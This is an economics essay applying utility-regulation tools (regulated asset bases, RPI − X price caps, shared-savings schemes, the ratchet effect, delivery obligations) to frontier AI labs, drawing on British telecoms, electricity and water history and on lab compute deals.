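Meta found another way to keep a data centre off its balance sheet. In 2025 it formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for a two-gigawatt project in Louisiana, and a company created by Blue Owl borrowed more than $27 billion. Clifford Chance explains that Meta has a four-year lease, with options to renew for four years at a time, and has guaranteed a minimum value for the site. If a company guarantees that a $10 billion site will be worth at least $8 billion when it leaves, and the site is then worth only $5 billion, the company pays the $3 billion difference. The company therefore carries much of the owner's risk that the site will lose value.

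| Arrangement | Owner of the equipment or site | Who pays if it stands idle | Would a rule on the lab's own assets count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Lab | Lab | Yes |
| Finance lease | Leasing company | Lab | Usually |
| Operating lease | Leasing company | Lab, until the lease ends | Only the right to use it for the agreed term |
| Take-or-pay contract | Cloud owner | Lab, up to the minimum payment | No |
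| Partner-owned site | Partner owns the site, and sometimes the chips | Depends on the contract | In part at most |
| Joint venture with a value guarantee | Joint venture | Mostly the company that gave the guarantee | Only the lease |

A regulator could count a lease at the present value of its promised rent, but it would first have to choose how many years to include. At a discount rate of 8%, rent of $1 billion a year is worth $3.3 billion over a four-year first term and $9.8 billion over 20 years if every renewal is included. Counting only the first term would reward companies for signing short leases they expected to renew, while counting every renewal would include payments they had not promised to make.

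Take-or-pay contracts set minimum payments, like those Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers, that cover both capital and services. If a lab promises to pay $2 billion a year for five years, those payments are worth about $8 billion today. If a quarter of the price covers electricity and staff, the capital part is worth about $6 billion. Even that may be too high, because Clifford Chance warns that credits for poor service can reduce a seemingly firm commitment. Contracts also differ in how firm they are. Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but it would be a mistake to count the full amount as Anthropic's investment, because SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says that either side can end their agreements.

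Partner-owned sites, such as those in the Anthropic Direct programme, need a different rule. The regulator could count the capacity as Anthropic's and the building as the partner's, but it would then need accounts from property and power companies that have never built an AI model. Guarantees complicate things further. Google has promised to cover the lease payments of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud provider, if Fluidstack can't pay, so Google could bear the loss on a data centre that it neither owns nor uses. Some chip manufacturers give similar guarantees to lenders.

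The simplest way to avoid double counting would be for the owner of each physical site to report the chips installed there, their cost, the main users and any guarantors. The regulator could then choose the figure that fits its purpose. To find out how much compute a lab controls, it should count what the lab uses, whoever owns it. But an allowed return on an asset base has to go to whoever paid for the asset, so a rule setting returns on rented compute would have to cover cloud owners, including those with no frontier model of their own.

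### Training runs and idle chips

A regulator that applied the "used and useful" test to a lab would have to define use. A power station passes when it supplies electricity, but chips training a model supply nothing to customers for weeks or months, and the model may never be released.

Unlike a cancelled power station, a failed training run leaves behind working equipment, and the chips can start another job the next day. Suppose a lab spends three months of year one using the $6 billion of chips to train a model that it abandons. A quarter of the first year's regulated charge is $0.42 billion. If the regulator disallowed that amount, the lab would lose money on equipment that was in constant use, and would have a reason to avoid risky experiments. It would be better for the regulator to include the chips in the base if they were doing real work, and to judge the training run separately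 as research spending. Prudence would be no easier to judge, but a failed experiment would no longer be a reason to disallow the cost of the chips.

Idle chips deserve different treatment depending on why they are idle. Some are spare capacity for busy hours, like the reserve power stations that electricity regulators accept. Others have no customer. The H200s that Anthropic is reportedly giving up may sit idle for this reason if SpaceX can't find someone else to rent them. Regulators could get the information to tell these cases apart, since lenders to chip-rental businesses already ask for live performance data. It would be harder to know whether a quiet month was a lull or the start of a long decline.

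Some chips are idle because the building or power isn't ready. Adding the unpaid return to the asset base during the delay is reasonable for a power line, which will be worth about as much when it opens, but for chips it would widen the gap between the asset base and what they can still earn. If the $6 billion batch spends its first year in a warehouse, the unpaid return raises the asset base to $6.48 billion, while the chips' remaining four years of earnings are worth only $3.91 billion at the assumed fall in rents.

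## Price caps and shared savings

A company with a regulated asset base earns more when it spends more. Under a price cap, the regulator instead limits what customers pay for several years ahead, and the company keeps the difference between the price and its costs. A lab under a cap would therefore profit from needing fewer chips. But the regulator has to choose the right limit, and the company can widen its margin by giving customers worse service.

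### Littlechild's formula

Before the British government sold BT, it needed a way to control the company's prices. The Department of Industry wanted to set a maximum and a minimum rate of return. Alan Walters, Margaret Thatcher's economic adviser, preferred a levy on profits that depended on BT's output. Ministers asked Stephen Littlechild to judge between the two. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (2024), he recalls that he rejected both in a draft of December 1982 and then had about a week in January to write up an alternative. He borrowed it from an earlier plan for a BT bond, under which the company would have kept its price rises at least two percentage points below inflation.

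His report, *Regulation of British Telecommunications’ Profitability* (1983), proposed the rule that economists call RPI − X, after the retail price index:

**yearly rise in the average price ≤ inflation − X**

The regulator fixes X for the whole period. If inflation is 5% and X is 3, a service that costs £100 can cost up to £102 next year. After five such years it can cost up to £110, but general prices will have risen by 28%, so customers pay about 13.5% less in real terms.

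The cap applies to the average price of a basket of services, weighted by what customers buy, so a company can raise some prices if it cuts others. Suppose local calls bring in 60% of revenue and long-distance calls 40%. If the cap limits the average increase to 2%, the company could raise local prices by 6% and cut long-distance prices by 4%, because 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2. BT's prices moved in a similar way. The economist David Sappington reports in a review of telephone regulation that the price of its peak-time long-distance calls fell by more than 60% in real terms between 1984 and 1993, while line rental rose by about 5%. Competition probably explains part of the fall.

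Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on X within weeks, but they took about 15 months. The Treasury wanted 3 to 5 points and perhaps as many as 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. They settled on three points below inflation for five years, on a basket that included long-distance calls, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. Without those calls X would have been much smaller, because BT had been using them to subsidise local ones. The number was largely political, since a higher X meant lower bills but also a lower sale price for BT. Beesley and Littlechild (1989), in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom*, say that this system leaves more room for bargaining than American regulation does.

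Sappington describes a more systematic method that compares the industry with the rest of the economy. If the industry's productivity can grow by 4% a year against 3% elsewhere, and its input prices rise by 0.5% against 1.5%, then X is (4 − 3) + (1.5 − 0.5) = 2. Regulators often add a "stretch factor" to X for the extra savings they expect the cap to encourage. The US Federal Communications Commission added 0.5 percentage points for AT&T in 1989.

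Under cost recovery, a company that cuts its yearly costs from £90 million to £80 million has to pass on the £10 million at its next rate case. Under a five-year cap, a company that makes the same cut at the start keeps £50 million before the regulator resets the price. If its yearly costs instead rise by £10 million at the start, it loses £50 million. Because some costs are outside a company's control, British Gas had a modified formula, RPI − X + Y. The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* explains that Y passed the cost of buying gas, nearly half of the company's total costs, on to customers.

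### Strong incentives and excess profit

A company has the strongest reason to cut costs when it keeps all the savings, but its customers may then pay far more than the service costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole set out the standard theory of this trade-off in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). In their model, a company knows its own costs better than the regulator does, and cutting them takes effort that doesn't appear in its accounts.

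Suppose a regulator knows only that a company's yearly costs are either $800 million or $1,000 million, with equal probability. Either kind of company can cut its costs, but each further cut is harder. Saving $100 million takes effort that managers value at $25 million, and saving $200 million takes effort worth $100 million. The regulator sets an allowance, repays the company's actual costs and adds a share of the gap between the two:

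**profit = company's share × (allowance − costs) − value of effort**

The allowance has to be high enough for a high-cost company to break even, because customers need the service whether the company's costs are high or low. The company cuts costs until saving another dollar would take more effort than its share of that dollar is worth.

| Share the company keeps | Costs cut ($ million) | Bill, high-cost company | Bill, low-cost company | Average bill | Profit of low-cost company |
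|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 925 | 825 | 875 | 100 |
| 100% | 200 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 200 |

In the middle row, the allowance is $950 million. The high-cost company spends $900 million and keeps $25 million, which just covers its effort. The low-cost company spends $700 million and keeps $125 million, or $100 million after effort. A full cap produces the largest savings, but the average bill is the same as with no savings because the low-cost company keeps the benefit.

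The best share of savings for the company to keep depends on how uncertain the regulator is about the company's costs. If the two possible costs were $100 million apart, customers would do best when the company kept 75% of its savings. If they were $400 million apart, customers would do best with pure cost recovery, under which the company keeps none of its savings.

Offering the company a choice can work better than setting any single share. Suppose the company can either take a fixed $710 million or have its costs repaid. The low-cost company takes the fixed sum, cuts its costs to $600 million and makes $10 million after accounting for its effort. The high-cost company would lose $190 million on the fixed sum, so it chooses cost recovery. The average bill falls to $855 million. Sappington similarly argues that a regulator can set a more demanding X in a price cap if a company that can't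 meet it can choose cost recovery instead.

### One allowance for all spending

A regulator can also cap a company's total revenue. The network that carries 50 billion kilowatt-hours at 3.3 cents each collects $1.65 billion. If it carries 55 billion, it can collect another $165 million under a price cap, but under a revenue cap of $1.65 billion it must lower its price to 3 cents. A revenue cap suits a network, whose costs hardly depend on how much electricity it carries. It would suit an AI lab much less, because every extra user needs computing. Sappington cites a finding by Crew and Kleindorfer that a company under a tight revenue cap may charge more than an unregulated monopolist would, since it can reach the cap with fewer sales and lower costs. A lab under a revenue cap could likewise serve fewer people at a higher price.

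Capping revenue does not by itself remove the bias towards capital, because the company may still earn a return on whatever it spends on equipment. Ofgem tried to fix this with the price controls it introduced in 2013, called RIIO (for "Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs"). The National Audit Office's *Electricity networks* (2020) explains that each network received one allowance for running costs and capital spending together and shared any difference with its customers. With an allowance of 1,000, spending of 900 and a sharing rate of 40%,

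**company's gain = 0.4 × (1,000 − 900) = 40**

and customers get the other 60. If the company spends 1,100, it loses 40 and customers pay 60.

Under this kind of control, the regulator also adds a fixed percentage of spending to the asset base, whatever the company buys. Suppose a district needs more capacity, and the company can either build a substation for $100 million or pay local factories and battery owners $80 million to cut demand at peak times. Under the old treatment, with an allowed return two points above the cost of capital, the substation is worth about $17.5 million to shareholders over 40 years and the payments are worth nothing. With a combined allowance of $100 million and 70% of any spending added to the base, the substation is worth $12.3 million to shareholders and the payments $9.8 million. The company also keeps 40% of the $20 million it saves by choosing the payments,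 so it ends up $5.5 million better off than if it built the substation. If it kept less than about 12% of the savings, it would choose the substation.

However, a fixed allowance also rewards a company for not building. Suppose its revenue includes $10.5 million a year for a $100 million power line ($8 million in return and $2.5 million in depreciation). If the company delays the line for three years, it collects $31.5 million before building it. A sharing rate reduces this gain, and regulators can add obligations to deliver the line. But the delay may be sensible if demand has grown more slowly than expected, and the company knows more about demand than the regulator does. Maintenance is also easy to postpone, because the damage may not show until the price control has ended.

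### Caps and investment in practice

American states began replacing cost recovery with other rules for local telephone companies in the 1980s, and they did so at different times, so economists could compare them. Greenstein, McMaster and Spiller (1995), in *The Effect of Incentive Regulation on Infrastructure Modernization*, studied how quickly the large local companies installed fibre-optic cable and digital equipment. Sappington summarises their estimates for fibre between 1986 and 1991, compared with cost recovery:

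| Rule | Extra fibre installed |
|---|---|
| Price cap alone | 100% |
| Earnings sharing alone | 50% |
| Temporary freeze on rate cases | 40% |
| Price cap with earnings sharing | almost none |

Under earnings sharing, customers receive part of any profit above a threshold. In the typical plan Sappington describes, the company keeps everything up to a 14% return, half of any profit between 14% and 16%, and nothing above that. This can discourage good projects. A project with an even chance of making $12 million or losing $10 million is worth $1 million on average. But a company already earning 14% would keep only $6 million of the gain and bear the whole loss, so it would lose $2 million on average.

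That explains why sharing might slow investment, but not why it helped on its own yet cancelled the whole effect of a price cap when the two were combined. The states that combined them may have differed in other ways, and the estimates do not separate out plans that simply ordered companies to modernise. Other researchers found that incentive regulation had little effect on modernisation. Ai and Sappington (2002), in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, studied a longer period, 1986 to 1999, and found more modern networks under price caps, earnings sharing and rate freezes than under cost recovery, but no systematic difference in total investment or profit. Costs were lower under price caps only where local competition was strong enough. So caps seem to have changed what telephone companies bought more than how much they spent, which is what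 a regulator would hope for if the Averch–Johnson bias was the problem.

A price cap can favour the company too much, as it did with British electricity networks. The National Audit Office reports that by 2019 transmission companies expected to spend 16% less than Ofgem's RIIO price controls allowed, and distribution companies 3% less. They would keep about half of the difference. Ofgem had designed the system to give shareholders real returns of roughly 2.5% to 10.5%, with only the best companies near the top, but the companies forecast an average of 9.2%. Ofgem estimated returns of 5.25% to 5.75% for companies on the London stock market, most of which carry more risk than network companies.

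Underspending accounted for only 1.2 points of the 9.2% return, and other performance rewards for another 1.5. The remaining 6.5 points, which networks earned without beating any target, exceeded the stock market average. The auditors blamed Ofgem for giving too little weight to recent market evidence when it set the basic return, and estimated that this cost customers at least £800 million. Some targets were also easy. Ofgem set its targets for power cuts so far ahead that distribution companies were already beating them when the price control began.

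It is hard to tell how much of the underspending was real efficiency, because a company also underspends when its allowance is too generous or it postpones work. Service did not obviously suffer. Ofgem's *RIIO-ET1 Performance Summary 2020-21* (2022) reports strong reliability at every transmission company in the last year of the price control.

Water companies, by contrast, appear to have invested too little. Oxera cites the Independent Water Commission's finding that the government and the regulator pressed for low bills in the reviews from 2009 onwards and rejected plans for new reservoirs. The commission concluded that this pressure played an important part in the apparent underinvestment. A tight limit on bills can hold back building even when companies want to invest.

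### Choosing what to cap in AI

A price cap for AI needs a unit to apply to. Labs usually charge software developers by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than an average word. Tokens are easy to count, but customers don't want them for their own sake. If a lab complies with a cap by cutting its price from $10 to $8 per million tokens, but its next model uses 40,000 tokens for a job that used to take 20,000, the price of the job rises 60%, from 20 cents to 32 cents.

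A cap per task, such as fixing a software fault or summarising a contract, would be closer to what customers buy. But the regulator would have to define the tasks, check the results and update the list as people found new uses for the models. A cap per chip-hour would be easier to enforce, and it would apply to cloud owners, who show more signs of market power. But an hour is worth more on some Nvidia chips than on others, so the regulator would have to revise the basket of chips often.

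Quality is hard to hold constant under either price caps or shared savings. Telephone companies can save money by employing fewer repair staff, so regulators measure service and attach payments to it. Some require a company that installs a line late to pay the customer a daily fee. A lab could save money by compressing a model so that it runs on fewer chips, letting it reason for less time, or passing some questions to a smaller model. A regulator could check for this with a secret set of test questions. If the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 81% while the price per answer stayed the same, the price per correct answer would rise by 11%, and the regulator could lower the cap to match.

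The test would have to stay secret, and it still wouldn't measure speed, style or which questions a model refuses to answer. The regulator could instead require the lab to keep selling the same version of a model for a fixed time, but that version would occupy chips that might otherwise run a better one.

### Setting X when prices collapse

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen far faster than any telephone charge. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a particular test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions was falling about 40-fold a year. These estimates predate the chip shortage of 2026, which has raised chip rents, so the recent pace may differ.

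In 1983 the MP Tim Eggar asked whether the RPI − X formula assumed that equipment would not become much cheaper, according to Hansard (1983). That objection is far stronger for AI. If costs fall 40-fold in a year, a drop of 97.5%, and inflation is 3%, X would have to be 100.5. The formula can still set a cap, but a small error in judging the trend becomes a much larger error in the price. For example, if a batch of work costs a lab $10 to supply this year and the regulator expects a 40-fold fall, next year's cap would be 25 cents.

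| Actual fall in cost | Cost next year | Capped price | Result for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | $1.11 | $0.25 | Price covers 23% of cost |
| 40-fold | $0.25 | $0.25 | Breaks even |
| 900-fold | $0.011 | $0.25 | Price is about 22 times cost |

Laffont and Tirole's trade-off implies that a regulator this uncertain should let the company keep only a small share of its savings. That is close to cost recovery, so the regulator would again have the difficult job of finding out what a lab's chips and experiments should have cost. Resetting the cap every few months would make it more accurate but leave the lab little time to profit from a saving.

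The regulator could avoid forecasting by tying the cap to other companies' prices. Sappington suggests basing X on the performance of an industry as a whole, so that a company does not tighten its own cap by doing well. For AI, the natural benchmark would be the price of the cheapest open-weight model that passes the same tests. But if such a model exists, customers can use it and hardly need the cap.

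A lab with fixed prices would have had to absorb the rise in chip rents in 2026. A term like the Y in British Gas's price cap could pass the increase on to customers, but the lab would then have less reason to economise on compute. It would also let Google charge its own lab a high rent for cloud capacity and collect it from the lab's customers.

A combined allowance would treat rented and purchased chips alike, so a lab would have no reason to buy servers just to enlarge its asset base. But the regulator would need to forecast spending reasonably well. Anthropic's compute expenses almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If a regulator had allowed for growth of 50%, the company would have overspent by about $5.5 billion and, at a sharing rate of 40%, lost $2.2 billion for serving more customers and doing more research than expected.

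### Whether a cap would matter

If prices are already falling faster than a regulator would demand, a cap only adds paperwork. This is a strong argument against capping the prices of models that several companies can match. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because a falling price can hide a growing margin. If a lab's cost per task drops from $5 to 50 cents and its price drops from $10 to $2, customers pay 80% less, but the price has gone from twice the cost to four times the cost. A regulator would need cost data to detect this.

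The argument failed for chip-hours in 2026 because rents rose. If a cap had required H100 rents to fall by 20% a year from January, the permitted rent in October would have been about 37% below the market rent. Chips were scarce, and the high rents encouraged cloud owners to build more data centres. The cap would have caused queues, and labs that got chips at the capped rent could have profited by reselling time on them.

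The case for a price cap is strongest for the newest models. Measures of falling prices track the price of a given level of performance only after a model has reached it. When one lab releases a model that can do a job no other model can, customers have no rival's price to compare, and the lab can charge almost as much as the work is worth to them. Littlechild wanted price caps to protect customers until competition arrived, and they could do so during the few months when a lab is ahead of its rivals.

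A lab's lead over its rivals is probably too short for a regulator to negotiate a price cap. Goldstein and Salib think rivals can match the best model cheaply after about six months, while the British government and BT needed 15 months to agree on a single number. A limit on how fast a model's price may rise could apply automatically from the day of release. But the lab would choose the launch price, and it would start high because later increases would be limited. It could also escape the limit by releasing a slightly different model under a new name. A cap on the launch price would avoid both problems, but the regulator would have to decide what a new capability is worth before anyone had used it.

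The high price of a new model also pays for the research behind it. Based on Tom's Hardware's estimates for the first half of 2026, Anthropic needs revenue of about 3.5 times what it spends on compute for customers just to pay for all its compute, before staff and other costs. A regulator who looked only at the cost of serving customers would mistake that markup for monopoly profit.

A binding price cap on the newest models would reduce investment in the race to build them. In Tullock's model, total spending is proportional to the prize, so a cap that cut the prize by a fifth would cut spending by a fifth, and the regulator would not have to inspect chip purchases. Unlike a limit on one company's asset base, the cap would affect every lab at once. But it would reduce useful research as readily as duplicated effort, and it would have less effect on labs that also sell in countries without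 a cap.

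## The ratchet effect when controls are reset

A price cap gives a company a reason to cut its costs, but only until the regulator sets the next cap, when it looks at what the company has been spending. A company that has shown it can manage on less will probably be allowed less, so it may prefer not to show that it can. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The idea comes from studies of central planning, where managers held back output because a factory that beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year.

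### A saving that does not pay

Suppose a company can supply its service for $100 million a year, or for $80 million if its managers make an effort whose burden they value at $12 million a year. The effort is worth making because it saves $20 million a year. The regulator allows $100 million in the first year and then sets a new allowance for the second. This example ignores discounting.

| Company's choice | Allowance in year 2 ($ million) | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total gain |
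|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the saving | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the saving, and the regulator cuts the allowance | 80 | 8 | −12 | −4 |
| Makes the saving, and the regulator keeps its promise | 100 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If the company expects the cut, it does better to leave its costs at $100 million. Customers then pay $200 million over the two years.

They would do better if the regulator could credibly promise $95 million a year. The company would make the saving and gain $6 million, and customers would pay $190 million. But once the regulator has seen costs of $80 million, it can save customers another $15 million by breaking the promise. A company that foresees this won't make the effort.

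The regulator could avoid the problem by allowing $92 million in the second year, which would pay for the effort. However, the accounts don't record managers' effort, and every company would claim that its savings had taken a lot of it.

### What the regulator can promise

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied an enterprise that knows the rule by which its results will change its future targets. Applied to a company's costs, such a rule might be

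**next allowance = this allowance − k × (this allowance − this year's costs)**

where k is the part of any underspending that the regulator takes off the next allowance. Suppose k is one-half and the company makes a special effort that saves $1 million this year only. Its allowance is $500,000 lower next year, $250,000 lower the year after, and so on, until it has given back the whole $1 million. It gains only by having the money sooner, which at a discount rate of 8% is worth about $140,000. The company will therefore make the effort only if it costs less than 14 cents for each dollar saved. If k were one-tenth, the limit would be 44 cents.

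That is a weak incentive, but the company can at least calculate it if the regulator has committed to the rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic to assume that the regulator can't commit. In their model, only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner observes the firm's first-period output, then sets whatever terms it prefers for the second period. A productive firm earns more in the second period if the planner still thinks it may be unproductive, so it has a reason to produce as little in the first period as an unproductive firm would.

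A firm that pretends to be less productive also loses the bonus on the output it holds back. In many cases the planner therefore pays a higher bonus in the first period than it would in a one-off deal, to find out what the firm can do. If the two kinds of firm are similar and the future matters a lot, this costs too much and the planner lets them go on behaving alike. In a 1983 draft of the paper, Freixas and colleagues also describe a harsher method, in which the planner learns how productive a firm is by setting first-period terms so tough that only a productive firm would operate.

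They point out that a planner who can commit is never worse off, since it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. But the promise may not be believed, a new planner may not feel bound by it, and something unforeseen may happen. Writing long-term plans for many firms is also expensive. All of this applies to regulators too, and Freixas and colleagues give another example of the effect, in which a regulated firm's price falls as it becomes more efficient.

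Tirole and Laffont (1988) analysed a similar problem in which the firm may also quit after the first period. In the example above, a company that could quit would keep its $8 million and leave. A water company can't do this because it has a duty to serve, but a lab could move its training to another country.

Evidence from workplaces suggests that the effect is real but avoidable. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more work or cutting pay. They found a substantial ratchet effect, but it almost disappeared when they introduced competition, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. *The Ratchet Effect*, a 2024 paper in *Management Science*, uses nine annual surveys of managers. Managers' targets rose after a good year, but those who had done well tended to find the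 next target easier, most clearly where long-term commitments were more credible. Perhaps companies let good managers keep part of the benefit so that they stay, but a regulator facing voters has less reason to do the same for the companies it regulates.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to reset the control less often. Suppose a reorganisation costs $30 million once and saves $10 million a year. Under a five-year control, a company that reorganises in the first year keeps $50 million of savings and gains $20 million. If it has the idea in the fourth year, it would keep only $20 million of savings and lose $10 million, so it waits for the next control to start. The two-year delay forgoes $20 million of savings. Under an eight-year control, the reorganisation would still be profitable if it began in the fifth year. Oxera notes that even American cost recovery gives a company nearly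 the same incentive as a price cap if rate cases are rare, because the company bears its own overspending between cases.

But a long control also prolongs mistakes. The price controls Ofgem introduced in 2013 ran for eight years, and customers had to keep paying the generous returns that the National Audit Office later criticised.

Alternatively, the regulator can let the company keep each saving for five years, regardless of when the company makes it. The reorganisation is then worth $20 million to the company whichever year it happens, so the company has no reason to delay. Customers, however, wait five years to benefit from every saving, including those made just before a reset. The regulator must also check every year that a fall in costs is a real saving. Otherwise it may spend five years paying a company for postponing a repair.

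A regulator can also base a company's allowance on what other companies spend. If the allowance is the average cost of 12 similar companies, a company that saves $12 million lowers its own allowance by only $1 million. With four companies, the same saving would lower it by $3 million. Leaving the company's own costs out of its average removes this effect entirely, as long as the companies don't agree to hold back on savings.

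Finding companies similar enough to compare is difficult. When Littlechild was the electricity regulator for Great Britain, he had 12 regional distribution companies in England and Wales. Each sent him statistical evidence that it was among the most efficient once he allowed for its special circumstances, and one used local criminal convictions per head to explain its costs. He brought all 12 together to challenge each other's arguments, but nobody would speak, and he gave up after ten minutes. He eventually sorted them into three broad bands because he did not trust the model to support 12 separate numbers.

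Finally, the regulator can offer a menu of contracts. In the earlier example, a low-cost company earned $10 million by choosing a fixed sum of $710 million over having its costs repaid. But the regulator learns from this choice that the company's costs are low, and next time it can offer $700 million, which leaves the company no profit. If the company had instead chosen to have its costs repaid, it could have earned the $10 million next time. To make the fixed sum as attractive as before, the regulator has to offer $720 million now. If the company is equally likely to be high-cost or low-cost, this raises the average bill by $5 million.

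### The reopening of 1995

The British government set the first price controls for the 12 electricity distributors to run for five years from April 1990. On average, the controls let charges rise 1.3 percentage points a year faster than inflation. The companies soon became very profitable. One analyst put their earnings growth in the first year at 64%, when the market had expected about 4% a year. In 1992 a parliamentary committee asked Littlechild to review the controls early.

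Littlechild refused to lower prices, because he thought that breaking the five-year bargain would raise the cost of capital and encourage companies to ask for price rises when their costs went up. But the economist Dieter Helm doubted that lower prices would have stopped the companies from cutting costs, and thought the lack of intervention had, if anything, let them cut costs more slowly.

In the scheduled review, the companies submitted cost forecasts implying that, on average, charges did not need to fall in real terms. Littlechild was sure they could do better but could not prove it item by item. In April 1994 he made an opening bid that used the lowest conceivable figure for every cost, though he knew he could not justify all of them. It implied an immediate cut averaging 31% and further cuts of 3% a year. In August the two sides settled on an immediate cut of 11%, 14% or 17%, depending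 on the company, followed by cuts of 2% a year, and all 12 companies accepted.

At least one company had leaked the April figures, however, so investors expected something much worse and share prices jumped. The newspapers took this as proof that the regulator had been too soft. His team went over the decision in November and concluded that an early review would damage incentives.

Then the conglomerate Trafalgar House bid for Northern Electric, which was in the least efficient band. In February 1995 Northern Electric tried to fend off the bid by promising its shareholders a package worth £560 million. Hansard (1995) records that Littlechild decided on 6 March to look at the controls again, less than four weeks before they were due to start. He said this was partly because of the rise in share prices and Northern Electric's package. The announcement took £3.5 billion off the value of electricity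 shares within hours, according to The Independent's *Power shares gain ahead of Offer review*.

The August cuts took effect in April as planned. The Independent's *Still room for growth in electricities* reports that in July Littlechild added a further cut of about 11% for the following year and raised the yearly reduction from 2% to 3%. For a typical company with a 14% first cut, a charge of £100 would have fallen to about £79 in real terms by the fifth year under the August terms, but it fell to about £70 under the July terms. Over the five years customers paid roughly 8% less than the companies had agreed to.

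Littlechild had let the original controls run their full five years, so he didn't take back any savings under them. He reopened an agreement that had not yet begun. Even so, after one company revealed how much money it could spare, the whole industry got a tighter cap. The takeover bid had brought out information that managers would otherwise have had good reason to withhold.

The reopening doesn't seem to have stopped companies from becoming more efficient. *Price Controls and Competition* (1998), from Littlechild's own office, OFFER, credits the tighter controls with reducing both costs and profits. It reports that average distribution charges had fallen by about 25% in real terms since 1994–95. This gives Helm's view some support. But nobody knows how far costs would have fallen under the August terms, and fear of another takeover bid gave managers a separate reason to cut costs.

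Even a regulator that keeps its promises can't bind the government. In 1997 a new Labour government imposed a one-off tax on the profits of the privatised utilities. Littlechild now suggests that companies negotiate their controls with customers and other interested parties, and that regulators adjust the controls more quickly as conditions change. Frequent small adjustments would weaken the reward for cutting costs, but a regulator is more likely to stick to a rule that doesn't produce embarrassingly high profits.

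### Hidden efficiency in AI labs

Suppose a government limits a lab to 100,000 chips, and the lab finds a training method that gets twice as much work out of each chip. If the lab reports this, the regulator halves next year's limit to 50,000 chips, which returns the lab's effective computing power to its level before the discovery. Counting the work of one chip under the old method as one unit, the lab gets 200,000 units in the first year and 100,000 in the second. If it uses the method without reporting it, it gets 200,000 in both years.

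An electricity company can hide a possible saving only by not making it, because lower costs show up in its accounts. A lab can use its discovery while hiding it, because its chips stay just as busy and an inspector who counts them or measures their power use will see no change. Concealment would therefore waste less than in electricity, but it would leave the regulator with a poor idea of what the lab can do.

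The lab would also have to hide indirect signs that it had found a better method, such as a sudden price cut or a much faster model, so it might keep its prices up. Unlike DeepSeek, it would have a strong reason not to publish the method, because publishing would give away the discovery and reduce the lab's own computing budget.

If the regulator limited spending instead, the lab could pad its forecasts. The electricity distributors did this even though they had audited accounts and a fairly predictable business. A lab growing as fast as Anthropic could defend almost any forecast. If next year's allowance were based on this year's spending, the lab would also have a reason to use up its budget by renting unneeded chips in December.

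Comparing labs would help less than comparing electricity networks did. There are about six leading developers, and they differ far more than neighbouring networks do. Google and Meta use AI chips to run search and advertising as well as to train models, while Anthropic has no such business. With six companies, a statistical model that includes any five differences between them can usually fit their costs perfectly, even if those differences don't affect costs. Regulators can use open-weight models to learn how much computing a given level of performance needs, but only after somebody has published a model that reaches it.

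Competition would limit the damage, much as it did in the experiment by Charness and colleagues. A lab that left a better method unused would lose customers to its rivals, so labs would probably keep looking for better methods. But competition gives them no reason to tell the regulator about those methods.

The regulator could promise not to tighten the limit when a lab becomes more efficient. That might work if the limit is meant to save money. If it is meant for safety, the promise would be hard to keep and perhaps wrong to make, because a method that doubles the work each chip can do may bring a dangerous capability a year closer. The regulator would want to know about such a method immediately, and would then be under pressure to act on it. It would do better to require labs to report their training methods, with penalties for concealment, than to rely on them to volunteer information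 that will be used against them.

### Limits that can only tighten

People also use "ratchet" for a rule that can become stricter but never looser, such as a cap that the government may lower but not raise. This differs from the ratchet effect. If the government fixes the yearly reductions in advance, nothing a company reveals will change them, so the company gains nothing by hiding its efficiency, though it does have a reason to build before the rule starts.

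Suppose a rule bars a lab from ever running more chips than it has on 1 January. The lab has 60,000 and thinks there is an even chance that it will want 100,000 next year. Without the rule, it would wait to find out before buying more. With the rule, each extra chip it buys now will bring a profit of $30,000 if the lab needs it and a loss of $10,000 if it doesn't. The expected gain is $10,000 a chip, so the lab buys all 40,000 before the limit takes effect. Announcing the limit has therefore raised the lab's capacity by two-thirds and led it to spend $1.6 billion, at $40,000 a chip, on chips it may not need.

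The government can reduce this rush by basing the limit on a date before the announcement, though companies that expect a rule will start building when they hear rumours. After the limit takes effect, a lab will be reluctant to retire old chips if it would lose the right to replace them. If regulators can't undo a reduction that proves too severe, they may be cautious and make each one small, and labs will have a reason to fight every one.

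A limit can also cause both problems if it only ever tightens, at a pace that depends on what companies show they can do. Freixas and colleagues mention research by Yao on car-emission standards, where the regulator also can't commit to future standards. A carmaker that demonstrates a cleaner engine may find that next year's standard requires one. If a compute limit worked this way, labs would hurry to install chips before it began and then play down what they could do with them.

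## Delivery obligations attached to investment

A delivery obligation is an enforceable duty to produce a stated result in return for permission, money or a return on investment. Regulators use it when they want a company to build something and doubt that a price or a budget will make it do so. For example, an electricity network company with a fixed allowance can make money by delaying a power line, so the regulator makes building the line a condition of its licence. A company under such an obligation gains by proving that it has delivered, whereas a lab that expects its limit to tighten has a reason to play down what it can do.

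### What makes a duty enforceable

An enforceable duty has a measurable result, a deadline, an inspector and a consequence for failure. A promise to improve the water network has none of these, but a company could promise to replace 284 kilometres of water main by March 2030, with an independent engineer checking the work and repayment due for each kilometre not replaced. Without a deadline, the company can keep postponing the work. Without an inspector, it judges its own compliance, and without a consequence, the duty is only a statement of what the company expects to do.

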